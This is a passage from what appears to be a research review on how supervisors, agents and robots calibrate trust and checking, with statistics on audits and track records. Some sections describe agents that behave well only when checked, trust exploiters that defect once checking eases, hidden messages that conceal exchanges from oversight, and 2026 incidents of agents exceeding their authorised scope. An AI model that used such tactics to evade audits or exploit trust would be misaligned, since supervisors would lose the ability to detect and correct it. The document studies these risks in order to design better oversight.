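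Digital signatures would prevent anyone from altering a report on the way, but they cannot show that the signer did the work. If C's maps are wrong 5% of the time and B catches nine errors in ten, A receives a wrong map 0.5% of the time. That rises to 5% if B signs everything without looking, and A cannot tell the difference from the signature, just as the robot at the kerb cannot distinguish an attentive supervisor from a tired one. A therefore has to test B's checking from time to time, for instance by planting errors.

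Some reports are deliberately false. Tomašev and colleagues describe clients who try to ruin a competitor by reporting failures that never happened, agents that collude, and *Sybil attacks*, in which one attacker creates many identities. TIP's discount for distrusted sources gives little protection against a Sybil attack. Suppose *x* trusts drone A at 0.5, as before, and one attacker posing as ten strangers sends her ten reports of 0.99. She trusts each stranger at only 0.3, but applying the equation once for each report raises her trust in the drone to 0.77, above the 0.64 that she reached after hearing from a colleague she trusted at 0.8.

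Tomašev and colleagues propose giving every participant a cryptographic identity and requiring agents to post a deposit that they lose if their work proves bad. An identity lets *x* see who signed a report, but it stops Sybil attacks only if new identities are expensive or somebody vouches for them. Automatic penalties could also help an attacker. If a sudden drop in reputation cancels an agent's permissions, a burst of false complaints could shut down a sound agent and disrupt everyone who depends on it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest limiting how quickly reputation changes, but that would also delay the response to an agent that had become dangerous.

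### Trust between AI agents

Agents on a team also have to decide how much to check each other. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) measures this by how much an agent will pay to check. In Chen's game, four agents can escape only if one volunteers the correct four-part password. Each agent knows the answer to one arithmetic puzzle. For the other puzzles, it can see who endorses an answer but not the answer. In each round an agent can pass, spend one of its four coins to see a puzzle and solve it, or volunteer a password. A wrong password kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, the game eliminates one agent at random.

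Three of the agents run the same language model. The fourth, D, follows a script that makes it right or wrong on a fixed schedule. The others can only infer D's errors from conflicting endorsements or from a volunteer's death. To separate trust from general caution, Chen compared each model with a version of itself that had no memory of earlier games. The table gives the average number of checks per game.

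| Model | No memory of earlier games | D always right | D wrong in the first game only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 |

With a reliable partner, the first four models checked about 60% to 85% less than they did without memory. GPT-5.4-mini checked 41% less, though Chen's main text and appendix are inconsistent on whether that drop is statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash checked about as much with memory as without it.

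After a partner failed in the first game, most models never came to check it as little as they checked a reliable partner. Sonnet was an exception and made almost the same number of checks either way. To test trust that had already formed, Chen had D play three correct games and then fail twice. Opus then averaged 2.51 checks in the games where D was right, compared with 1.33 when D never failed, and Sonnet averaged 2.87 compared with 2.20.

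Models also differed in which teammates they checked. After a failure in the first game, GPT-5.1 aimed 48% of its checks at D, up from 7% without memory, and Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed 28%, up from 3%. Opus and Sonnet kept aiming about a quarter of their checks at D, so their extra checks also fell on teammates that had done nothing wrong.

Checking declined again as D went on playing correctly, but for most models it did not return to its lowest level within the eleven games. Chen reports that two consecutive failures sustained suspicion far longer than two failures spread apart. Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at D after consecutive failures and 24% after spread ones. For Opus the figures were 53% and 37%. A Beta model that only counts failures would assign D the same trust in both cases. The total number of checks hardly differed (2.23 and 2.27 a game for Opus, 2.13 and 2.11 for Sonnet), so the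 spacing of the failures seems to have changed which agents the two models checked but not how often they checked.

GPT-5.1 earned the most coins under every schedule and Gemini 2.5 Flash the fewest. Of the Flash agents that died, 99% died because nobody volunteered. Chen concludes that making agents check each other as much as possible is not a safety policy. That is reasonable where delay is dangerous, as it is by design in this game, but a hospital robot that cannot decide can usually stop and wait. The samples were small, with five runs for the reliable partner and ten for each schedule of failures. D's mistakes were also honest, so the game did not test how an agent would treat a partner that earned its trust in order to exploit it.

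### Copies of one model

Most of the drop in checking also came from the other three puzzles, whose owners ran the same model as the agent doing the checking, so these agents were largely learning to trust copies of themselves. By Chen's figures, checks of D made up roughly a quarter of the drop for Opus and Sonnet, and only about a twentieth for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which seldom reached D's puzzle because it came last.

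Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Suppose five agents check a route and the majority decides. If each is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only 0.9% of the time. If all five always make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, no better than a single agent. Even if they share only half of their errors, the majority is wrong about 5% of the time, and adding more copies will not reduce that much.

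Tomašev and colleagues call this dependence on a few models "cognitive monoculture" and list it among the threats to a whole network of agents. It also undermines one verification method they consider, in which several agents judge a result and those in the majority share a reward. Copies of one model that make the same mistake would outvote a different model that had noticed it, and collect the reward.

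Copies do have one advantage for a supervisor, since her experience with one carries over to the others. If forty robots run the same software and each has made fifty crossings, she has a record of 2,000 crossings for that software. If one robot fails to notice wheelchairs, she has reason to check all forty. The shared record does not cover problems specific to one robot, such as a worn sensor or a dirty lens.

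### Guarantees in place of reputation

If a machine can prove what it did, others don't need to rely on its reputation. *Scaling Trust*, a programme of nearly £50 million run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), aims to build tools that let agents coordinate securely even when they have competing goals. The programme thesis, ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026), describes these tools as infrastructure for contracts between agents, in a sense broader than legal contracts. For example, a person could share her financial history with a lender and receive cryptographic proof that the lender had deleted it after making its decision.

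ARIA's programme focuses on coordination and leaves it to the rest of the industry to make agents more capable or align them with their users' wishes. ARIA expects to make progress even with agents that are "stupid" and "misaligned". An agent would turn its user's wishes into a security policy, negotiate a shared policy with other agents, choose or design a protocol, and report back in a form that the user can verify. Cryptographic methods are still too slow for many uses. Secure hardware is already practical but gives weaker guarantees, so ARIA suggests using it where less is at stake.

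ARIA has divided the work into open-source tools, fundamental research, and an Arena where teams will compete in adversarial tests for a multi-million-pound prize pool. It has begun funding projects and is accepting applications for tools and research on a rolling basis. Its criteria for success include real-world demonstrations, industry adoption, and formal guarantees.

Such a guarantee covers only what the contract states. Agent C could prove that it ran the agreed mapping program on the agreed data, but if the program mistakes a glass door for an opening, the map will be wrong even though the proof is valid. Proofs are therefore more useful against tampering and broken promises than against unintentional errors. Secure communication can also work against the supervisor. The thesis lists hidden messages, which conceal the true nature of an exchange from oversight, among the abilities that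 could give agents an advantage over people.

### When the system has to trust a person

A chain of delegation may lead back to a human, and a system then has to judge how far to rely on that person. *Computational models of artificial and natural trust in robotics* (Vinanzi, Romeo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 101 papers from 2013 to 2023, calls a robot's trust in others *artificial trust*. In its example, a robot sets a table with someone who often drops plates. The robot learns not to trust that person with plates, offers to carry them itself and suggests that the person bring the cutlery.

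Azevedo-Sa, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Bi-directional Model for Natural and Artificial Trust in Human–Robot Collaboration*, use one model for trust in both directions. They describe each task by the level of each capability it requires, from 0 to 1, and each agent by a belief about the levels it has. Capabilities can include honesty or benevolence as well as skill. For a single capability, the chance of success is

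[1 / (1 + exp(*b* × (required level − actual level)))]^*z*

where *b* and *z* are positive numbers that describe the one who trusts. Trust is the product of these chances over all the capabilities, averaged over the belief. When a robot does the trusting, *b* is very large, so the robot expects success if the person's level exceeds the requirement and failure if it does not.

Suppose a robot sends its supervisor camera images and tracks how well she judges them. At first it considers every level of skill from 0 to 1 equally likely. She correctly judges an image of difficulty 0.6, so the lower limit of its estimate rises to 0.6. She then misjudges one of difficulty 0.8, so the upper limit falls to 0.8. The robot now trusts her completely with images of difficulty up to 0.6 and not at all with images above 0.8. For an image of difficulty 0.7, its trust in her is 0.5.

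In this form, the model gives too much weight to single results. After one correct answer, the robot completely trusts her with every easier task, even if she guessed. If she then misjudges an image of difficulty 0.3, the lower limit falls to 0.3, but one more success at 0.6 restores it, and the mistake no longer affects the model. A failure also counts against every capability the task needed. If a task requires eyesight of 0.9 and patience of 0.2, and she fails it at the first attempt, the robot concludes that her patience is at most 0.2, although poor eyesight is the more likely cause.

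Azevedo-Sa and colleagues tested how well the model predicts human trust in an online experiment with 284 participants. It predicted people's trust across different tasks better than existing models did. They tested the robot's trust only in simulation. *Using Trust for Heterogeneous Human-Robot Team Task Allocation* (Ali, Azevedo-Sa and colleagues, 2021) discusses using the same model to divide tasks between people and robots.

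A robot that knew its supervisor's limits could send a difficult image to a colleague who was better at judging such images, or ask for a second opinion late in a long shift. But somebody has to decide when the supervisor was wrong for the model to work. If the robot decides this itself, and counts it as her mistake whenever she stops a crossing it considered safe, it will trust her least when she disagrees with it, which is when her judgement is most needed.

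## How much checking can a good record replace?

Tomašev and colleagues propose that clients monitor an agent less as its reputation grows. How much less depends on the resources a check takes, the harm a failure would do, and the failure rate the agent's record can rule out.

### When to skip a check

Suppose the hospital supervisor also oversees software agents that pay suppliers. Checking a payment takes $2 of her time, and a wrong payment costs the hospital $100. Let *p* be the probability that a payment is wrong. If a check always catches a mistake, checking costs $2 and skipping the check costs *p* × $100 on average. She should therefore skip it when

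*p* < cost of the check / harm from a failure

The threshold here is 2/100, or 2%. If a wrong payment would cost $1 million, the threshold is two in a million. An agent that gets one payment in a thousand wrong can make the small payments unchecked but not the large ones.

If a check catches only half of all mistakes, it prevents half as much harm, so the threshold doubles to 4%. The higher threshold doesn't make the unchecked payments any safer. When the harm is large, improving the check may help more than any rule for when to skip it.

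A supervisor who doesn't have time for every worthwhile check must also count the losses she could have prevented elsewhere. If she could spend the same two minutes preventing an expected loss of $20 on another task, checking this payment effectively costs $20, and the probability of a $100 mistake needed to justify the check rises to 20%.

### What a clean record can establish

The supervisor does not know *p* and has to infer it from the agent's record. If the agent fails with probability *p* on each trial, independently of the others, it gets through *n* trials without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which so long a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

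(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean trials, the bound is 1%. The table shows how long a record she needs before the bound falls to her threshold.

| Harm from one failure | Threshold with a $2 check | Clean trials needed | Time at 30 checks an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 2% | 150 | 5 hours |
| $10,000 | 0.02% | 15,000 | 500 hours |
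| $1 million | 0.0002% | 1.5 million | 50,000 hours |

At 2,000 working hours a year, the last row comes to 25 years. Cheaper checks don't reduce the total cost of building the record, because halving the cost of a check also halves the threshold and so doubles the number of trials. The checks therefore always cost about three times the harm from one failure, which is $300 in the first row and $3 million in the last.

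These figures assume a perfect record. With one failure, the bound is about 4.7/*n*, and she would need about 240 trials instead of 150 for the small payments.

The 95% bound is a cautious standard. If she considered all failure rates equally likely at the start, her average estimate after *n* clean trials would be 1/(*n* + 2), which falls below 2% after 49 trials. Using the average minimises her expected losses if that starting assumption is right, but the bound gives her more protection against an agent that has merely been lucky.

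Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied the same formula to self-driving cars. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its cars were no worse, a company would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years. If the cars' death rate were the same as human drivers', the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to estimate it to within 20%, which would take about 400 years. Injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths, so a few million miles without one could be enough to support a claim about their rates.

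Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, had already reached a similar conclusion about computers in aircraft and other critical roles. They asked how long a program that has run for a time *t*₀ without failing will continue to run. For an observer with no prior knowledge, the chance that it survives a further time *t* is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

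A program's clean record gives only an even chance of another clean period of the same length. To have an even chance of a billion hours without failure, one would first have to watch the program run without failure for a billion hours, or more than 100,000 years.

Finding and fixing faults helps less and less as testing goes on. In Littlewood and Strigini's example of a command and control system, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so each later repair removes less risk.

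### Evidence from before the record

A supervisor usually starts with some knowledge. *Conservative Bayesian inference* lets her use what she knows without claiming more than she can justify. She states only part of her belief, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is below this target", instead of assigning a probability to every possible failure rate, as ordinary Bayesian inference requires. The method then finds, among all the distributions that fit her statement, the one that gives the least support to the claim she wants to make.

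Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, derived that worst case. Let *θ* be her prior confidence that the failure rate is no higher than a target *ε*, and let *b* be the higher rate that she wants to rule out. If the system has not failed, the worst case puts probability *θ* on a rate of exactly *ε* and the rest on a rate just above *b*, because a system that is only slightly too dangerous is the hardest to tell from a good one. After *n* clean trials, her confidence that the rate is at most *b* is at least

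*θ*(1 − *ε*)^*n* / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)^*n* + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *b*)^*n*]

Zhao and colleagues set a target of a car 100 times safer than human drivers. The next table shows the record needed for 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as human drivers. It also shows the results of the same calculation for the payment agent, with a target 100 times better than each threshold.

| Prior confidence in the target | Miles without a death | Clean payments, $100 harm | Clean payments, $1 million harm |
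|---|---|---|---|
| None used (the 3/*n* rule) | 275 million | 150 | 1.5 million |
| 90% | 69 million | 40 | 380,000 |
| 10% | 476 million | 260 | 2.6 million |

Strong prior evidence cuts the record needed by about three-quarters, while weak prior evidence makes it longer than the simple rule requires. But an assessor who starts with 90% confidence in a much stricter target is already close to 95%, and if she started at 95%, the formula would require no trials. The calculation also gives no support for a rate below the target, however long the record, because her prior statement contained no reason to believe in one.

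The conclusion then depends on what justifies the 90%. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that a developer's past successes could. If all *n* systems produced by a development method have been good, an observer who started with no view should put the chance that the next one is good at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is only 86% after five. Zhao and colleagues suggest using simulations, or verifying a simple safety subsystem that can stop the car and does not use machine learning. Engineers may be able to prove things about such a subsystem that nobody can yet prove about a large neural network.

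### Random audits

A supervisor who has reason to check less can still audit a random sample, such as 5% of payments. Each wrong payment then has a 5% chance of being audited. After *k* wrong payments, the chance that she has caught at least one is 1 − 0.95^*k*, which passes 50% at *k* = 14 and 95% at *k* = 59.

If a supervisor checks a random one in 20 payments, an average of 19 wrong payments go through before she catches one. That would cost $1,900 if each payment were $100, which may be a reasonable price for skipping 95% of the checks, but $19 million if each were $1 million. Audits can reveal that an agent has begun to make frequent small mistakes, but they offer almost no protection against a single disastrous one.

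They reveal it sooner when the agent makes mistakes more often. If it makes 15 payments an hour and 10% are wrong, she will catch the first mistake after about 13 hours on average. If 2% are wrong, she will need about 67 hours.

Audits also build a record slowly, because the *n* in 3/*n* is only the number of payments she checked. At a 5% audit rate, 150 clean audits take 3,000 payments. The other 2,850 add nothing to the record unless somebody would have noticed and reported a mistake in them.

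The supervisor need not spread her audits evenly. Zhao (2026) notes in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that testers can concentrate on cases likely to fail, as long as they correct for this afterwards. Suppose 10% of payments go to new suppliers, and the supervisor spends half of her 30 audits on them. She finds three mistakes in those 15 payments and none in the other 15. The raw failure rate is 3/30, or 10%, but weighting each group by its share of payments gives an overall estimate of 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 0%, or 2%. She has also learned to keep checking payments to new suppliers.

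### Trust as less frequent checking

So far the agent's behaviour has not depended on how often the supervisor checks. *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (Han, Perret and Powers, 2020) models the two parties as players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each player earns 1 if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 2 and the cooperator loses 1. A player who checks what the other did loses 0.25.

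The classic strategy for this game, tit-for-tat, copies the other player's previous move, so it has to check every round. Han and colleagues add a *trusting cooperator*, which plays tit-for-tat until the other player has cooperated three more times than it has defected. After that it keeps cooperating and checks only a quarter of the time. If a check reveals a defection, it goes back to tit-for-tat. In a game of 50 rounds with a cooperative partner, it makes about 15 checks instead of 50.

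A *trust exploiter* takes advantage of the truster by cooperating just long enough to be trusted and then defecting. Ignoring its own checking costs, it earns 3 over the first three rounds, then 2 per round until the truster checks, and nothing afterwards. By comparison, a partner that always cooperates earns 50 over the game.

| Chance of a check per round after trust | Exploiter's average earnings | Honest partner's earnings |
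|---|---|---|
| 25% | 11 | 50 |
| 5% | 39 | 50 |
| 2% | 64 | 50 |

With these payoffs, exploiting the truster becomes worthwhile when the truster checks less than about 3.5% of the time. This threshold would be higher if the game were shorter or betrayal had a larger payoff.

Han and colleagues simulated a population of 100 players who tend to copy more successful strategies. Trusting cooperators were the most common type when each check reduced a player's payoff by up to about 0.3. When the reduction was larger, players who always defect took over. Trust did best in long relationships. In games of about 20 rounds with very high stakes, trust exploiters dominated because the remaining rounds could not offset the gain from one betrayal. Trust also reduced cooperation overall when checks barely reduced payoffs and trusters seldom made them, because skipping a check then saved little and risked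 a large loss.

The model involves no human participants, and its checks are always accurate. It also applies only to a partner whose behaviour responds to the risk of losing trust. A robot with a worn sensor makes the same mistakes whether or not anyone is likely to check, so an audit can detect its failures but cannot deter them. For a system that does respond, Han and colleagues suggest concealing when trust begins, because the exploiter in their model knows exactly when its partner will start to check less often.

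### Trials that are not independent

The 3/*n* rule assumes that trials are independent. If failures come in bursts, a long clean record may mean only that no burst has started yet. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) therefore uses two unknown probabilities, one that any given execution fails and one that an execution fails immediately after another failure. Suppose an agent fails on 1% of payments overall, but after a failure the next payment fails 90% of the time. Its failures then come in runs of ten on average. This agent has a 73% chance of making 300 clean payments in a row, compared with 5% if its failures were independent, so such a record is only weak evidence against a 1% failure rate.

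Agents that share a user, a database or a set of instructions can fail together for similar reasons. *AgentS4D* (2026), a test of risks in workplace agents, shows one way to allow for this. Many of its test cases derive from the same 76 tasks, so the researchers calculate margins of error by repeatedly resampling whole tasks, with all their cases, instead of individual cases.

Running many copies of one model also raises the risk that many will fail at once. Suppose each of forty agents has a 1% chance of a serious failure on a given day. If the failures are independent, there is a 33% chance of at least one, and usually only one. If the agents always fail together, there is a 1% chance that all forty fail. The average is 0.4 failures a day in both cases, but a supervisor who can deal with one failure may be unable to deal with forty at once. Models built separately are not fully independent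 either. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which different teams wrote versions of the same program. The versions still failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone.

Mistakes in the record also matter. If a reviewer notices only half of the failures, 300 clean reviews support a bound of 2% instead of 1%. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that can stop a car's planned manoeuvre. Their invented log has 50,000 decisions, including two unnecessary interventions and two missed dangers. If the log recorded only "four failures", a reader could not tell whether the car had been overcautious four times or had missed four dangers. They show that even deliberately cautious use of such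 coarse data can lead to dangerously optimistic claims. Some outcomes are also hard to classify, because a safe result after braking does not show that the car needed to brake.

### Conditions and systems that change

A record also describes a particular mix of tasks. GPT-4o, for example, scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. A user whose work was 80% like the first test and 20% like the second would see a success rate of about 84%. If those proportions were reversed, the rate would be about 62%. Zhao uses these results to argue that reliability is a property of a system as used by a particular group of users. He adds that wording matters too. In one study, changing only the prompt's format shifted the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an older model, by up to 76 percentage points.

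A fault that rarely causes failures on one task can cause them often on another. Zhao describes a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. No realistic record would reveal such a fault. It would do little harm while people used the software in the same way, but someone who used it differently might trigger it every day.

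An old record can still provide some evidence after conditions change. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a self-driving car that has driven through the winter and is about to drive through the summer in the same city. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous, and 80% confident that the failure rate in each season is below 1 in 10,000. For a claim of less than 1 failure in 1,000 scenarios, 1,000 winter scenarios without failures provide about as much support as 120 such summer scenarios. Additional winter driving provides less and less support, because it cannot remove the assessor's doubt about whether summer is more dangerous.

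In that example the car stays the same. If a developer replaces the software, the assessor has less reason to believe the new system is no worse than the old one. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires test evidence to come from the same software version as the claim it supports. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists more changes after which a claim may lapse, including new sensors, tools, tasks, users and permissions. It calls for an analysis of each change's impact. A small change may need only a few targeted tests.

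Frequent updates limit what a record can establish. Suppose forty payment agents each make 15 payments an hour, eight hours a day, and the developer updates their software every ten working days. They make 48,000 payments between updates. A 5% audit covers 2,400 of them, which is more than enough for the 2% threshold. But even checking all 48,000 would fall far short of the 1.5 million needed for the million-dollar payments.

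Clean checks are weakest as evidence when a system can tell that it is being checked. If an agent recognises every check and behaves well during it, 300 clean checks provide no evidence about its unchecked payments. The supervisor can remove one clue by waiting until the agent has made its payments, then choosing which to audit from a log the agent cannot alter. But the agent can still see how large each payment is. It could handle thousands of small payments honestly and cheat only when a large one arrives, as Han and colleagues' exploiter waits until it is trusted. Audits of the small payments would not reveal this.

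Disclosures in 2026 showed that agents sometimes exceed their authorised scope. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during evaluations with faulty configurations. In August, OpenAI published a report on an incident in which its agents had attacked an outside company during an evaluation. Neither case gives a failure rate for ordinary work, because the evaluations were not a random sample of it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, also found that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had taken part together, so they were not hundreds of independent trials. The faulty configurations in Anthropic's case also show that a supervisor has to test the barriers around an agent as well as the agent.

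### Limiting harm and widening autonomy in stages

The million-dollar case requires a very long record because the harm is so large, but the supervisor may be able to reduce the harm. If the payment software blocks any payment above $1,000, the threshold rises from two in a million to 0.2%, and the record she needs falls from 1.5 million payments to 1,500. If the hospital can also recover 90% of a wrong payment within a day, the harm falls to $100 and 150 payments are enough.

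Even with a cap on each payment, forty agents that each made 15 wrong payments of $1,000 in an hour would lose $600,000, so she also needs a limit on what the whole fleet can spend before somebody checks. Evidence from design is most convincing for these limits, because a spending cap can be a few lines of ordinary code that an engineer can inspect and test. But a spending cap doesn't prevent harm that can't be measured in money or can't be reversed, such as the release of patients' records.

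She can also extend an agent's freedom gradually. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes this argument for new aircraft. Flight tests might provide 1,000 flights, while all the aircraft of one type may make hundreds of millions. At the start, a regulator needs only enough confidence for the first six months, when few aircraft will be flying. Experience from those months then supports confidence in the next six, with a larger fleet. Salako and Muhammad report that Bishop and others have put this idea, called "confidence bootstrapping", into mathematical form for self-driving cars.

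Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an agent that has made 1,000 clean payments has a 91% chance (1,000/1,100) of making the next 100 without a failure. For the next 1,000 the chance is 50%, and for the next 10,000 it is 9%. If the supervisor always extends the agent's permission by a tenth of its record, each stage has a 91% chance of passing without a failure. These chances multiply, so after a little over seven stages, when the record has doubled, the chance that all of them were clean is 50%, the same as for 1,000 payments allowed at once. Stages limit how much is at risk before she looks at the evidence again, provided that she can take the permission back, but they do not make an eventual failure any less likely.

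In *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026) propose four stages for software agents: advising only, sharing the planning and work with people, doing restricted tasks under human review, and working more freely within limits that people can audit. An agent would advance by demonstrating reliability, but the framework has no formula for how much it must demonstrate, and its email agent example is only illustrative. In an earlier paper, *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents*, they write that true autonomy "cannot be declared by design". The conservative Bayesian calculations support a milder claim, that a well-designed agent usually still needs a track record, though a shorter one.

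A stage needs a stated requirement. Zhao suggests, as an illustration, accepting one version of a customer-support system for one group of customers only if the 95% upper bound on serious failures is below 2.5% per billing dispute. By the 3/*n* rule, that takes about 120 disputes without a serious failure. The approval would lapse after a set time or a significant change.

The software company GitLab likewise advises its customers to set an explicit success rate, measured over enough cases, before they give an agent more freedom. It also advises them to ask regularly, once an agent has passed, why its autonomy has not widened. One measure it suggests is how often people accept the agent's work, but this is a risky basis for reducing checks. If reviewers approve everything without looking, as some users of software agents do, even a bad agent will have a perfect acceptance rate. GitLab warns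 that a checkpoint nobody properly uses is worse than none. The supervisor would do better to count only the payments that somebody examined closely.

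## What happens when a system acts on a model of human trust?

So far the supervisor, or software working for her, has used estimates of trust to decide what to check. A robot that plans with such an estimate, like the one that clears bottles from a table before it attempts a wine glass, can also act to change how much she trusts it. Whether this helps her depends largely on what its designers reward it for. Language models raise a similar problem even without an explicit model of trust, because training on human approval rewards whatever people believe is good.

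### Planning with trust as a hidden state

*Planning with Trust for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) presents the planner for the table-clearing robot, which works alongside a person. The table holds three sealed water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. Whenever the robot reaches for an object, the person can let it continue or move the object herself.

They treat the task as a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a standard model of decisions made step by step when some of what matters is hidden. It has these parts:

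- The *state* is the set of objects still on the table, which the robot can see, and the person's trust from 1 to 7, which it can't.
- The *actions* are the objects the robot could reach for next.
- The *observations* are whether the person steps in and, if she doesn't, whether the robot succeeds.
- The *reward* is the team's score. The robot earns 1 point for clearing a bottle, 2 for the can and 3 for the glass. Dropping the can costs 4 points and breaking the glass costs 9, while a dropped bottle costs nothing. If the person steps in, the team scores zero for that object.

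Two sets of probabilities connect these parts. One describes how trust changes after each outcome, and the other describes how likely a person is to step in at a given level of trust. The robot estimates the probability of each level of trust, updates those estimates as it works, and looks for the plan with the highest expected total score. It may therefore choose an action mainly for its effect on trust.

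In the model, a person who thinks the robot will succeed with probability *b* lets it take the glass with probability *S*(3*b* − 9(1 − *b*)), where *S* is the logistic function and *b* rises with trust. If *b* is 0.6, she lets it continue 14% of the time, and if *b* is 0.9, 86% of the time. A robot that never breaks anything can therefore expect 0.4 points from the glass in the first case and 2.6 in the second. Clearing the bottles first builds trust at almost no cost, since people have little reason to stop it. (The formula is less plausible for bottles. Even someone certain of success would step in 27% of the time, because so little is at stake.)

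Chen and colleagues estimated the probabilities from 76 people online. Including trust improved the model's log-likelihood, a measure of fit, from −156.4 to −153.4, a small gain for a model with at least three more parameters. They then compared the trust planner with one that assumed trust never changes. That planner went for the glass first, then the can, then the bottles, while the trust planner started with the bottles and left the glass until last.

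| Effect of planning with trust | Online, 201 people | Real robot, 20 people |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions on the can | 54% lower | None at all |
| Interventions on the glass | 31% lower | 71% lower |
| Team score | Higher (*p* = 0.006) | Higher (*p* = 0.004) |

Average trust did not differ significantly between the two groups. The trust planner seems to have done better because people already trusted the robot by the time it reached for the glass.

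The participants didn't know it, but the robot in these experiments never failed, so every intervention was unnecessary. If it had broken the glass more than one time in four, the team would have scored more when the person stepped in. A planner that accounted for this would have no reason to build trust before reaching for the glass. But a planner built on the false assumption that the robot never broke glasses would still start with the bottles, even though moving three bottles safely is poor evidence that the robot can handle a wine glass. Chen and colleagues note that a robot might fail on purpose to lower the trust of someone who trusts it too much.

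They also compared their planner, which maximises the team's score, with one that maximises trust. The two behave similarly in this task, and the experiments with people were too small to show a significant difference. In 10,000 simulated runs, their planner did significantly better, but the reported statistics imply a gap of only about a tenth of a standard deviation, if the runs were split evenly. If the simulated people followed the learned model, their planner was bound to do at least as well, because it was built to get the highest score in that model. The result therefore mainly follows from logic, since more trust improves the score only if it changes what the person does for the better.

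*Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) adapts the model to motion planning. The robot estimates the person's trust from the incidents it meets, how well it handles them and whether the person takes over.

### Asking for help

A robot can also ask for help before the supervisor steps in. In *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, Mangalindan and Srivastava (2024) studied when a robot should ask if its supervisor has other work. Participants used a mouse to keep a cursor inside a moving ball while they watched a simulated robot collect objects from shelves. Working alone, the robot collected 96% of easy objects and 75% of hard ones, which had an obstacle in the way. The team earned 3 points if the robot succeeded alone, 1 if it asked for help and none if the supervisor interrupted it, and lost 4 if it failed.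 Tracking the ball well earned up to half a point.

Eleven people did 60 trials each and rated their trust on an 11-point scale. The fitted model of trust is linear:

trust now = 0.92 × trust before + effect of the latest event

For a hard object, the effect is +0.78 for a success, −0.43 for a failure and +0.52 for a request for help. An interruption has an effect of −0.12. Mangalindan and Srivastava conclude that asking for help can repair and increase trust. In their equation, however, repeated requests with hard objects move trust towards 0.52 / 0.08 = 6.5, so a request raises trust only when it is below that level. For example, one request raises trust from 5 to 5.12 but lowers it from 7 to 6.96.

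A second linear equation describes the supervisor's engagement with the tracking task, on a scale from 0 to 10. Engagement is usually higher when the robot asks for help, presumably because the robot stops and waits while she finishes tracking. The chance that she lets the robot attempt a hard object alone is

*S*(0.20 × trust + 0.40 × engagement − 2.7)

The software uses these equations to plan five trials ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. In a single trial, attempting a hard object alone is worth 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points if she doesn't interrupt and nothing if she does, while asking for help is worth 1. Leaving aside tracking and later trials, the robot should go ahead alone only if the chance that she lets it continue is above 80%. That requires a trust of about 4.4 when engagement is 8, 6.4 when it is 7 and more than 10 when it is 5. The full policy has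 the same pattern. The robot never asks for help with easy objects, and asks for help with hard ones only if engagement is below 5 or trust is low.

Five new participants worked with this policy and with one in which the robot never asked for help. The median score was 65.75 with the new policy and 57 without it, and participants interrupted the robot a total of 16 times instead of 23. Five people are too few to establish the size of the benefit. Some of the drop was also inevitable, because nobody can interrupt a robot that has already stopped to ask. A fairer comparison would include a robot that asks equally often but ignores trust.

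Under this policy, the robot asks for help with a hard object when it predicts that the supervisor would otherwise interrupt. Its chance of failure with a hard object is always 25%, so a request doesn't show that it is less sure than usual, as she would normally assume. When she trusts it and is absorbed in her other task, it goes ahead without asking, and a quarter of those attempts fail, so she can't treat its silence as evidence of safety. The designers chose this trade-off when they set the penalty for a failure at 4 points. By the same single-trial calculation, if the penalty were more than 5, the robot would ask for help with every hard object, however much she trusted it.

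### Exploiting distrust

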